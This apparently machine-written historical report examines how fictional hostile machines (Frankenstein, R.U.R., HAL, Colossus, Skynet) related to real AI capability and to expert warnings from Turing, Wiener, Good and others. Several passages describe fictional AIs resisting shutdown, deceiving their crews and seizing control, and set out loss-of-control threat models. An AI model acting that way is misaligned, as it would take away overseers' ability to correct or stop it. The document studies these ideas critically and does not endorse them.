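# How the gap between fictional AI danger and real AI capability shaped public and expert attitudes

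## The claim and what would test it

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people. Researchers founded the field in 1956. For most of the time since, a wide gap has separated what AI does in fiction from what real systems could do at the time. Writers on AI have often blamed this gap for how the public and experts came to think about AI's dangers.

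August 1997 is a convenient date for measuring the gap. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, James Cameron's 1991 film, the United States puts a computer system called Skynet in charge of its strategic defence. According to the BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators try to switch it off, it launches nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the counter-attack will devastate America, and three billion people die within a day.

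That same week, researchers were in Nagoya, Japan, for the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots held alongside a major international AI conference. The matches were open to the public from 25 to 28 August, and RoboCup (1997) scheduled the last day of the research workshop for the 29th, Skynet's date. Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998), in *RoboCup-97*, counted ten teams with physical robots and more than 5,000 spectators. According to Web Japan's *Soccer Tournament for Robots* (1997), play often stopped because the robots had bumped into walls or lost sight of the ball, and some of them broke down. IBM's Deep Blue, a stronger AI system, had beaten the world chess champion in May, as RoboCup notes in its own history, but it only played chess.

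A familiar account of this contrast's effects makes two claims. The first is that films taught the public to expect hostile machines. The second is that the weakness of real machines then made such fears look silly to experts, who went on to dismiss risks that deserved study. The Washington think tank ITIF (2016) described both a "paranoia about evil machines" that had run through popular culture for more than 200 years and a technology nowhere near what the movies portray. It concluded that policymakers should not take their understanding of technology from films. People who take the warnings seriously give much the same account, but with regret. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that "crazy sci-fi" had "sort of damaged" work on the risks of AI. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum contributor skluug quotes her to argue that advocates should stop disowning the comparison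 with *The Terminator*.

Confident statements of the claim about public attitudes are easy to find. *AI narratives*, a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, traces the common idea of AI as an embodied, super-human intelligence to hundreds of years of storytelling. In an article by Reynolds (2023), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, says pop culture has "huge power" over people's thinking. These are judgements by informed people, which are weaker evidence than a record of what audiences believed before and after they saw the films.

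One half of the claim could also be true without the other. Films might have frightened the public while experts ignored them and looked only at their own machines. The experts' attitudes also have two possible causes, the films and the weakness of the machines, which were present together for decades. Showing that fiction contributed to those attitudes would require reason to think that, without the films, experts facing equally weak machines would have given the warnings a fairer hearing.

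### Terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Human-level AI would match people across most intellectual tasks. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and reputation after the field has failed to meet its promises. AI winters offer an explanation of expert scepticism that doesn't depend on films. A researcher who has seen the field lose funding after making grand promises has a reason to distrust the next grand claim, whether it is about a benefit or a catastrophe.

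Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would improve very fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Skynet, which learns "at a geometric rate" in the film, is a loose fictional version of this idea. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

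People who warn about AI often argue that human-level AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, then to loss of control, and finally to an existential risk. A critic can dispute any of these steps. A human-level system might stay under control, or people might lose control of a system too limited to threaten more than one company or power grid. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to correct mistakes, but people could also lose control of AI that developed slowly.

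### Three expert responses

An expert who is not alarmed by such a warning may be responding in any of three ways, only one of which is refusing to think about it.

"It is far off" is a judgement about time. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told BBC News that researchers were "very far" from super-intelligent systems and that fundamental obstacles might stand in the way, as Futurism's *AI Researchers Hate The "Terminator" Movies With a Passion* reported. AI100 (2016), a long-running Stanford study that grew out of a 2009 panel of AI researchers, likewise "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat", a finding limited to the near term by the word "imminent". People who hold this view can still disagree about whether to start research on the problem now or spend the money elsewhere.

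An expert who says "It is unlikely even if built" accepts that the machine might be built but doubts that it would be dangerous. The expert might expect engineers to find the faults in testing, see no reason why a capable system should resist correction, or trust that many competing systems would keep one another in check. These claims about how advanced AI would behave or how people would manage it could be wrong, but an expert who makes one of them has engaged with the warning.

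In this report, "dismissal" means only rejecting a warning without examining the reasons for it. People usually dismiss a warning by labeling those who give it. The cryptographer Matthew Green once divided the AI safety community into those with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, treated the remark as a real question and answered that history has few examples of world-ending events, so experts and citizens draw on fictional ones. Green's remark has the form of a dismissal because it attributes a belief to its holders' supposed viewing habits and does not address their reasons. One short remark cannot establish that he never considered those reasons elsewhere, and the same caution applies to most of the quotable put-downs in this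 history.

Real statements about AI can combine a claim about the near future with a claim about what can exist at all. The overview of the 2016 Stanford report, available as AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2021), opens by calling the frightening portrayals in films and novels fictional, then states that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". The overview gives a technical reason for the claim about the near future, which is that AI systems were specialised and each application took years of focused research and careful, unique construction.

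The answers should be kept apart because the weakness of real machines supports some more strongly than others. Robots that lose sight of a football are good evidence that human-level AI is not close, but almost no evidence about how a human-level system would behave. An expert who concluded from the feebleness of current machines that the danger was far off was therefore reasoning soundly, at least for the years just ahead, while one who concluded that the danger was imaginary had skipped a step. Testing the claim about experts means finding out how often they made the second inference and whether films helped lead them to it.

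### Four effects that fiction might have

Fiction could raise fear, discredit warnings by association, direct attention to the wrong danger, or prepare people to think about a real one. A single film might have different effects on different viewers.

The claim that films raise fear is the simplest to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to watch either a film about hostile machines or something unrelated, then ask both groups about AI. They can also question the same people before and after a film's release, or check over many years whether fear rises before or after such films come out. A correlation between watching science fiction and fearing AI would be weaker evidence, because anxious people may seek out such films and technology enthusiasts certainly do.

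Discrediting by association means that a warning loses credibility because it resembles a film. Most of the available evidence is testimony from people who give such warnings. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Her remark describes the coverage but doesn't show how it affected readers. A direct test would give two groups the same written warning, add a picture of the Terminator for only one group, and compare how seriously each took it. Experts in the past can't be tested this way, so the nearest substitute is a published reply that cites a film instead of making an argument. skluug argues that people find the plot of *The Terminator* silly largely because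 an AI exterminates humanity in it. If so, the same people would find the claim that AI could do this absurd even without the film, and the film would explain less of the warnings' lost credibility.

The fullest source on misdirection is the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which distils four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants and does not claim to be a systematic review. It gives a practical reason why so many fictional AIs have humanoid bodies, which is that film and television need something to show and a human actor is easiest to film. The report warns that "false fears may misdirect public debate", so that humanoid robots crowd out questions about privacy, biased decisions or fragile digital infrastructure. Javorsky criticises a different error. She says people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when actual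 systems have no malevolence. The BBC similarly contrasts the lay image of a rebellious, malevolent AI with the danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses, careless programming, which it likens to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that follows its orders to ruinous extremes.

These critics agree that films mislead audiences about the danger of AI, but disagree about how. Bostrom and Javorsky think audiences are right to fear loss of control but wrong about how it would happen. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom the BBC also quotes, thinks the Terminator story makes people worry about things they probably needn't and distracts them from the issues that should concern them. Anyone testing this claim has to specify which of these errors they are looking for. A survey would have to ask people how they expect AI to do harm as well as how much they fear it, then compare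 the answers of people who know the films well with those of people who don't.

The films are also less uniform than the complaint suggests. In *The Terminator* (1984) Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the sequel because its operators try to shut it down. Neither motive is hatred, as skluug observes, and an AI that removes people because they might interfere with it is close to what many researchers fear. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew to protect its mission, and the BBC's *AI threats* describes it as misguided rather than evil. If audiences still remember malice, that may be due more to the posters, news pictures and chase scenes than to the plots.

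Preparation is the last effect in this list and the only one that would count in fiction's favour. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Javorsky told Scientific American. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare uses *The Matrix* to start conversations with her clients about deepfakes and elections. The best-known example from another field is asteroid defence. In an interview that skluug quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention just as the work of tracking asteroids was winning political support. Ord adds that a comet had already struck Jupiter and made the news, so the films can't be given all the credit, and he is not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought that fear of nuclear technology had partly helped, because it led developers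 to make safety part of their working culture. But that fear was grounded in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the workshop was mainly discussing non-fictional accounts. It would be evidence that fiction prepares people if viewers followed a factual argument about loss of control better than non-viewers, or if a researcher's or official's documented safety work began with a story.

### Why popularity shows none of them

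*The Terminator* cost $6.4 million to make and earned $78.4 million at the box office, according to the BBC, and picture editors still use its chrome skull to illustrate articles about AI. Ticket sales show how many people wanted to see the film, but not what they believed beforehand or whether seeing it changed their beliefs.

A film can reach a huge audience without having much influence on its views. ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million viewers, the largest audience for a television film up to then, according to Overpeck (2012) in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected it to win the country over, and supporters of deterrence feared it would. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of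 the broadcast, before and after the film. They found that it had not transformed views on armaments and nuclear war. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose, although the film's admirers had hoped it would weaken support for his policies.

Part of the explanation may be that opinion had little room to move. Overpeck cites polls that predate the film, including one from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, and others from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten supported a freeze. Overpeck also criticises historians who infer a film's effect from its content, including one who admitted that the influence of early atomic films was unclear and then asserted that they "must have had an effect on the audience".

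The broadcast did have some effect. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks beforehand and again afterwards, asking about feelings and expectations, whereas the opinion polls had concentrated on policy. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more on people's minds and their estimates of its probability had changed. They felt less able to influence events, yet were more inclined to join antinuclear activity. Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched, so a study that only compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed most of the change. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around the film, which is plausible, but without a group that had escaped the publicity, they could not fully separate its effect from that of other news that month.

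Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to AI. Americans in 1983 knew that the missiles existed, whereas for most of the last century people could encounter dangerous AI only in stories, and stories may influence people more when there is nothing to check them against. *The Day After* also aired on a single evening, while a viewer born in 1980 has seen hostile machines in cinemas, games and newspaper illustrations all their life. Surveys taken around one release would not detect such a gradual influence. That would require asking the public the same questions over decades, and until recently hardly anyone was asking them.

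## Rebellious machines and scientists' warnings before 1990

Stories in which an artificial being turns on its maker were already well over a century old when interviewers asked a national sample of Americans about computers in 1963. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the plot its usual name, although its creature is a living body, not a machine. The creature becomes hostile after people reject it. Victor Frankenstein runs from it on the night it wakes, strangers drive it away, and it murders his bride only after he destroys the companion he promised it.

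Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its people have destroyed their machines because a scholar argued that machines were evolving and would become their masters. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an article from Ithaca College, traces the idea of conscious machines that turn on their makers to this book.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are workers of artificial flesh, which a factory sells first to employers and then to armies. After one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like people, they rise up and kill every human but one. The danger in the play is the open hostility of slaves. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* summarizes the story as artificial servants rising up against their masters.

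Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, disliked this plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". His robots are industrial products with built-in safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

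Asimov's plots come from the ways these rules go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot, but its makers have strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive. At a certain distance from the spot, the order and the Third Law balance, so the robot runs in circles while the men who need the selenium risk dying from the heat. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated engineer tells a robot to go and lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical ones. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" because there would be no story if they worked perfectly. She found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to them.

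Scientists later warned of dangers closer to these mishaps than to Čapek's revolt, and the writers and scientists knew each other's work. According to *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, a French popular book on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, appeared in English in 1956 with a foreword by Asimov and the personal approval of the field's founder, Norbert Wiener.

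### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper set out the theory of the general-purpose computer, twice discussed the possibility of machines taking over in 1951. In a Manchester lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should then expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. In a BBC radio talk that May, he considered keeping such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and called it remote but "not astronomically remote". He did not explain why machines that surpassed people would also take control of them.

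Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed the dismissal of such dangers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He attributed to the "man in the street" the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain subject to its makers. On this basis, he wrote, many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and flatly contradicted Butler. Wiener blamed this dismissal on a poor understanding of how modern machines worked, not on films or novels.

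Wiener's own argument started from the speed of machines. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does but still understand it too late to act, as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. The power to stop a machine is useless to an operator who does not know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

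To show that machines could surprise their makers, Wiener described programs that played checkers (draughts). A simple program scores each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces won and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the games that were won, and continues with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He also noted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame and that chess programs had reached only a fair amateur standard, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

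Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of a country's nuclear button. Its programmers could not train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

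Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

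Wiener used the stories only as illustrations, and his point holds with just the examples of the war game and the bottle factory. Another passage comes closer to Čapek. In it, he wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners, and that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines improved.

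In a 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Norbert Wiener whether building computers with humanlike brains was "just science fiction". Wiener replied that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people were not realistic. He called the danger essentially intellectual laziness, because the word "machine" had misled people about what they could safely leave to machines.

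### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, then the dominant computer maker, wrote the best-known checkers program. He answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article that repeated Wiener's title and added "A Refutation". *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, a page on the Today in Science History website, reproduces the core of the reply.

Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, does not work by magic, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel allowed that programs might one day modify those rules, and that one machine might design a better one, but he insisted that someone would first have to tell the machine how. He concluded that anyone who disagreed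 must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel gave reasons for thinking that the danger would not arise even if people built the machines, but they answer only part of Wiener's argument. A machine might need a will of its own to rebel, and Wiener had invited that reading by bringing in Butler and the Greek slave. But the bottle factory needs no will to keep making bottles as its owner told it to, and the war machine ruins the country while following the rules its programmers gave it. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions is compatible with both cases, since an intention derived correctly from a badly stated goal can still be disastrous.

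Samuel's opening line also refers to a genie. Wiener had mentioned the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among his tales of magic that takes requests literally, and Samuel replied as though Wiener had credited machines with magical powers. This comes close to discrediting a warning because it resembles a story. But Samuel also argued his case, and the stories he had in mind were Wiener's own rather than Hollywood's.

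Samuel also did not rely on the weakness of existing machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published two years later, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and a serious attempt to hand difficult problems over to machines. In draft comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers could now be expected to "invade many of the domains" that Wiener had thought closed to them. He still accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears largely unjustified, because computers had contributed greatly to human progress. That was a fair judgement of the computers of 1981, but Wiener's warning about more capable machines had not yet been tested.

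### The IBM account

According to a much-repeated story, IBM had a commercial motive for reassuring people about computers. Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer, helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and he supervised AI projects at the company. According to the story, publicity for this work led shareholders to ask why IBM was paying for frivolities, and its marketing staff found that talk of thinking machines frightened customers. Around 1960 an internal report recommended that IBM stop supporting AI, and the company began telling the public that computers do only what people tell them to do.

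Later writers usually cite two histories for this, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993). Both rely heavily on interviews and were written long after the events. The trade newsletter The Four Hundred (2014) gives a more colourful version, in which Rochester returned from Dartmouth with a forecast that machines would do any human work within 20 years, and customers were frightened. But American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* attributes almost the same forecast to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who made it in the 1960s with a target date of 1985. The Dartmouth workshop did not come close to producing a thinking machine, as Hertog recounts in the college's alumni magazine.

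Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". That page and Samuel's articles show that IBM's experts publicly denied the danger, but not that sales worries were the reason. Some investors even seem to have liked the idea of a machine that learned. John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, two prominent AI researchers, recalled in an obituary of Samuel that IBM's head had expected a demonstration of the checkers program to raise the share price by 15 points, and that it did. The evidence for the internal report and the sales motive is also recollection. If both are true, at least one large employer of AI researchers had a reason to play down the dangers that was unrelated to the merits of Wiener's argument.

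IBM's message was also a fair description of most software. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that an ordinary program contained thousands of instructions, and that the programmer had to tell the computer how to do each thing as well as what to do. Anyone who had written such a program would have found it hard to imagine the machine having plans of its own.

### What Americans thought of computers

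Robert S. Lee's "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution" (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 1970) is the best early evidence on public attitudes. It draws on interviews with about 3,000 American adults, from a survey that Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson date to 1963 in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (1987).

Lee found two groups of statements that the same people tended to accept or reject together. One treated the computer as a beneficial tool that helps people in science, industry and space exploration. The other treated it as an "awesome thinking machine" that could think much as a person does and so challenged the special place of human beings. How strongly someone held one view had little or no relation to how strongly they held the other, so a person could admire the computer's usefulness and still be uneasy about a machine that thinks.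 A poll that asked only whether people were for or against computers would not have shown this difference.

HAL 9000 and Skynet cannot have caused the unease that Lee recorded in 1963, because neither had yet appeared. Older stories and the newspapers' habit of calling computers "electronic brains" might have contributed. Americans also had more immediate reasons for concern. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and describes a public argument about whether automation would free workers from drudgery or replace them. The arms race had also given people a real machine that could end the world. Hong finds a widespread "Frankenstein's fear" of thinking machines in these years, citing a comic poem of 1961 by Felicia Lamport in which the machines outwit their masters and menace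 mankind. Since the stories and the automation arrived together, Lee's single survey cannot separate their effects.

Later surveys found the same mixture of approval and worry. Reese and colleagues cite a 1971 national survey in which slightly more than half of respondents thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share thought computers would improve life. In a survey by the Government of Canada (1972), 53% felt there was almost no limit to what computers could do, but only 14% felt computers could think the way people can. That 14% is low for a public that had recently had the chance to see *2001* and *Colossus*, but without an earlier Canadian survey nobody can say whether the films had raised it.

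By the 1980s pollsters were asking about more practical matters. In a national Louis Harris survey, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, 60% of Americans said computers had improved the quality of life, and slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy. When Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans between February and May 1984, the year after *WarGames*, 52% agreed that the government could use new communication technology to invade people's privacy. None of their five attitude statements was about machines taking control, so the survey cannot show whether that fear was rising or falling.

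### Good, HAL, Colossus and Skynet

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, made the warning more specific in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

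I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion was too strong. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, so progress could slow down even with better designers. Good was also overconfident about dates, since he thought such a machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. But he recognized that the benefits depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction, and added that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

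While making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanley Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of AI research at MIT. In Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel, their work in the 1980s makes HAL possible. HAL's conduct follows from conflicting orders. Its basic function is to process information without distortion or concealment, but mission planners have instructed it to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and it starts killing the crew. Clarke's novel spells out the explanation, but the film leaves much of it to the viewer, so someone who saw only the film could easily remember the killings and forget the conflicting orders behind them.

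*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from a novel by D. F. Jones, is closer to Wiener's warning. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons so that no human error can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link with it, and launches missiles when the two governments cut the connection. The merged system then announces that it will abolish war by ruling mankind. It takes its purpose literally and pursues it without regard for anything else people value. Hong's summary of the film, that a computer gets out of control and enslaves humanity, is accurate but leaves out the purpose its makers gave it.

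*The Terminator* (1984) explains its machine far less. A soldier from the future gives Skynet's motive in a few lines, and the rest of the film follows one of its killer machines. It is the furthest of these films from Wiener's argument, because the only danger it shows is hostility and no engineer appears who could have written the instructions differently.

### Overpromising and the AI winters

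Between the releases of *2001* and *The Terminator*, AI researchers lost much of their credibility over their forecasts. According to American Heritage, Minsky said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He saw the combinatorial explosion as the main technical obstacle. A program that must choose among ten options at each step faces ten billion sequences after ten steps and a hundred billion billion after twenty. Methods that succeed on a toy problem can therefore fail on a real one, and a faster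 computer helps only a little. Lighthill was especially critical of attempts to build general-purpose robots, and he suggested that some of those who built them were catering to a public fondness for robots. He thus held the popularity of fictional machines against real research, but only as an aside to his main argument about the field's results.

British support for AI shrank to a few universities. Lam, a former member of a British research board, wrote about how a strong opinion like Lighthill's can spread through a funding system, and compared his board's group psychology with that of a jury. He noted that the public version of Lighthill's report did not mention individual research projects. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s, after disappointing work on speech recognition and growing pressure to fund research with clear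 military uses.

A second round of promises followed in the early 1980s. Companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists, and the Japanese and British governments launched large programmes in advanced computing. At a 1984 meeting of the American AI association, Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both seen the funding cuts of the 1970s, warned that inflated expectations would lead to an "AI winter". Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again.

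Researchers had forecast human-level machines within a few decades, and their sponsors could see that such machines were not arriving. That is enough to explain both AI winters without the influence of films. The same disappointments also made the warnings less credible. Good's intelligence explosion depended on a machine that Simon and Minsky had promised and failed to deliver, and funders who no longer expected such a machine had no reason to worry about controlling it.

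### WarGames and computer security

The military computer in John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) is dangerous for two reasons. It is easy to break into, and it cannot tell a game from a real war. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games, dials in over an ordinary telephone line and uses a password that the computer's designer left in place. He starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer, which has authority over the American missiles, keeps trying to win after he hangs up.

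This second danger, that a machine will take its goal literally, closely resembles the war-game machine that Wiener had described 23 years earlier. Wiener had also used noughts and crosses as an example of a game simple enough for a complete theory, and in the film's ending Lightman saves the world by having the computer play it against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. The resemblance doesn't show that the screenwriters had read Wiener.

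President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend it opened. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The reviews that followed led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed in September 1984. It set a national policy for protecting government telecommunications and computer systems and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in carrying it out.

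Few cases of fiction alerting officials to a real risk have such a clear sequence of events, but the film was not the only influence. In the summer of 1983 the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had already warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into computers that many users shared over telephone lines. The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted Ware while working on the script, and he told them that their break-in was plausible. The film therefore brought Reagan a warning that an expert had first published 16 years earlier.

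The directive dealt with intruders, eavesdroppers and foreign spies, but not with the film's other danger, a computer that pursues the goal of a game in the real world. This was reasonable in 1984, when teenagers were breaking into government computers and no machine could run a war. Congress later objected to a military intelligence agency having so much influence over civilian systems, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for unclassified federal computers.

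## Films and working machines, 1990 to 2005

The gap between fictional and real AI was widest from 1990 to 2005. Computer-generated effects let film-makers show machines that could do almost anything, and tens of millions of people bought tickets to see them. A real computer beat the world chess champion, but no machine could hold a conversation or reliably recognise the objects in a room.

### On screen

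Unlike the first film, *Terminator 2* (1991) includes an engineer, Miles Dyson, who is designing the processor that will become Skynet, using a chip salvaged from the first film's killer. When he learns what it will lead to, he helps destroy his work and dies doing so. One of the film's two robots is made of liquid metal and can take the shape of anyone it touches. The other is an older model that the human resistance has reprogrammed to protect a boy, and it obeys him even when he orders it not to kill.

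In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already defeated humanity. They grow people in pods for the energy their bodies give off and keep their minds in a simulation of the year 1999. This makes no sense as engineering, since a body gives off less energy than its food contains.

Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), a project he took over from Stanley Kubrick, reverses the usual roles of humans and machines, since most of the cruelty is human. A robot boy is built to love a mother, who then abandons him. People tear robots apart for entertainment, and the advanced machines that outlive humanity treat the boy kindly. Baker (2024) suggests in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* that films about AI can act as cautionary tales of machines surpassing human intelligence. That description fits *The Matrix* much better than *A.I.*

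The last two films come closer to the scientists' warnings. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the military gives Skynet control of its networks to stop a computer virus, not knowing that Skynet is the virus. The heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central computer but find that it has none, because the program is running on millions of ordinary machines. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer called VIKI takes its purpose literally, as Colossus did. It concludes that Asimov's First Law requires it to protect humanity from its own wars and pollution, so it orders household robots to confine people to their homes.

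The ticket figures below are estimates. Each is a film's gross in the United States and Canada, as listed by Box Office Mojo, divided by the average American ticket price for that year.

| Film | What its machines do | Takings | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Start a nuclear war, imitate people, travel through time | $205 million | 49 million |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Rule the Earth, simulate a whole world | $171 million | 34 million |
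| *A.I.* (2001) | Love, grieve, outlive humanity | $79 million | 14 million |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Spread through the internet, seize nuclear weapons | $150 million | 25 million |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Do housework, then impose a curfew | $145 million | 23 million |

The estimates count repeat viewers more than once and leave out other countries, video and television. Even so, the film with the kindest machines had by far the smallest audience.

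### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½–2½. It won two games, lost one and drew three. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's three main designers, explained its method in *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a collection edited by David Stork that compares HAL 9000 with real computers. A chess program gives each position a number, high if it favours White and low if it favours Black. It then looks ahead using the minimax rule, which assumes that White will always choose the move leading to the highest number and Black the move leading to the lowest.

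Chess is hard for a program to search because there are so many positions. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 positions after one move each. After five moves each there are trillions. A shortcut called alpha-beta reduces the trillions to millions. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can skip the other replies to that move. Deep Blue also searched critical lines much more deeply than the rest.

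Most of Deep Blue's speed came from chips that could only play chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives a speed of 2 to 2.5 million positions a second for each chip, and the 1997 machine had 480 of them. Its builders could not keep all the chips usefully busy at once, so the whole machine peaked at about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second and admired human champions for holding out so long.

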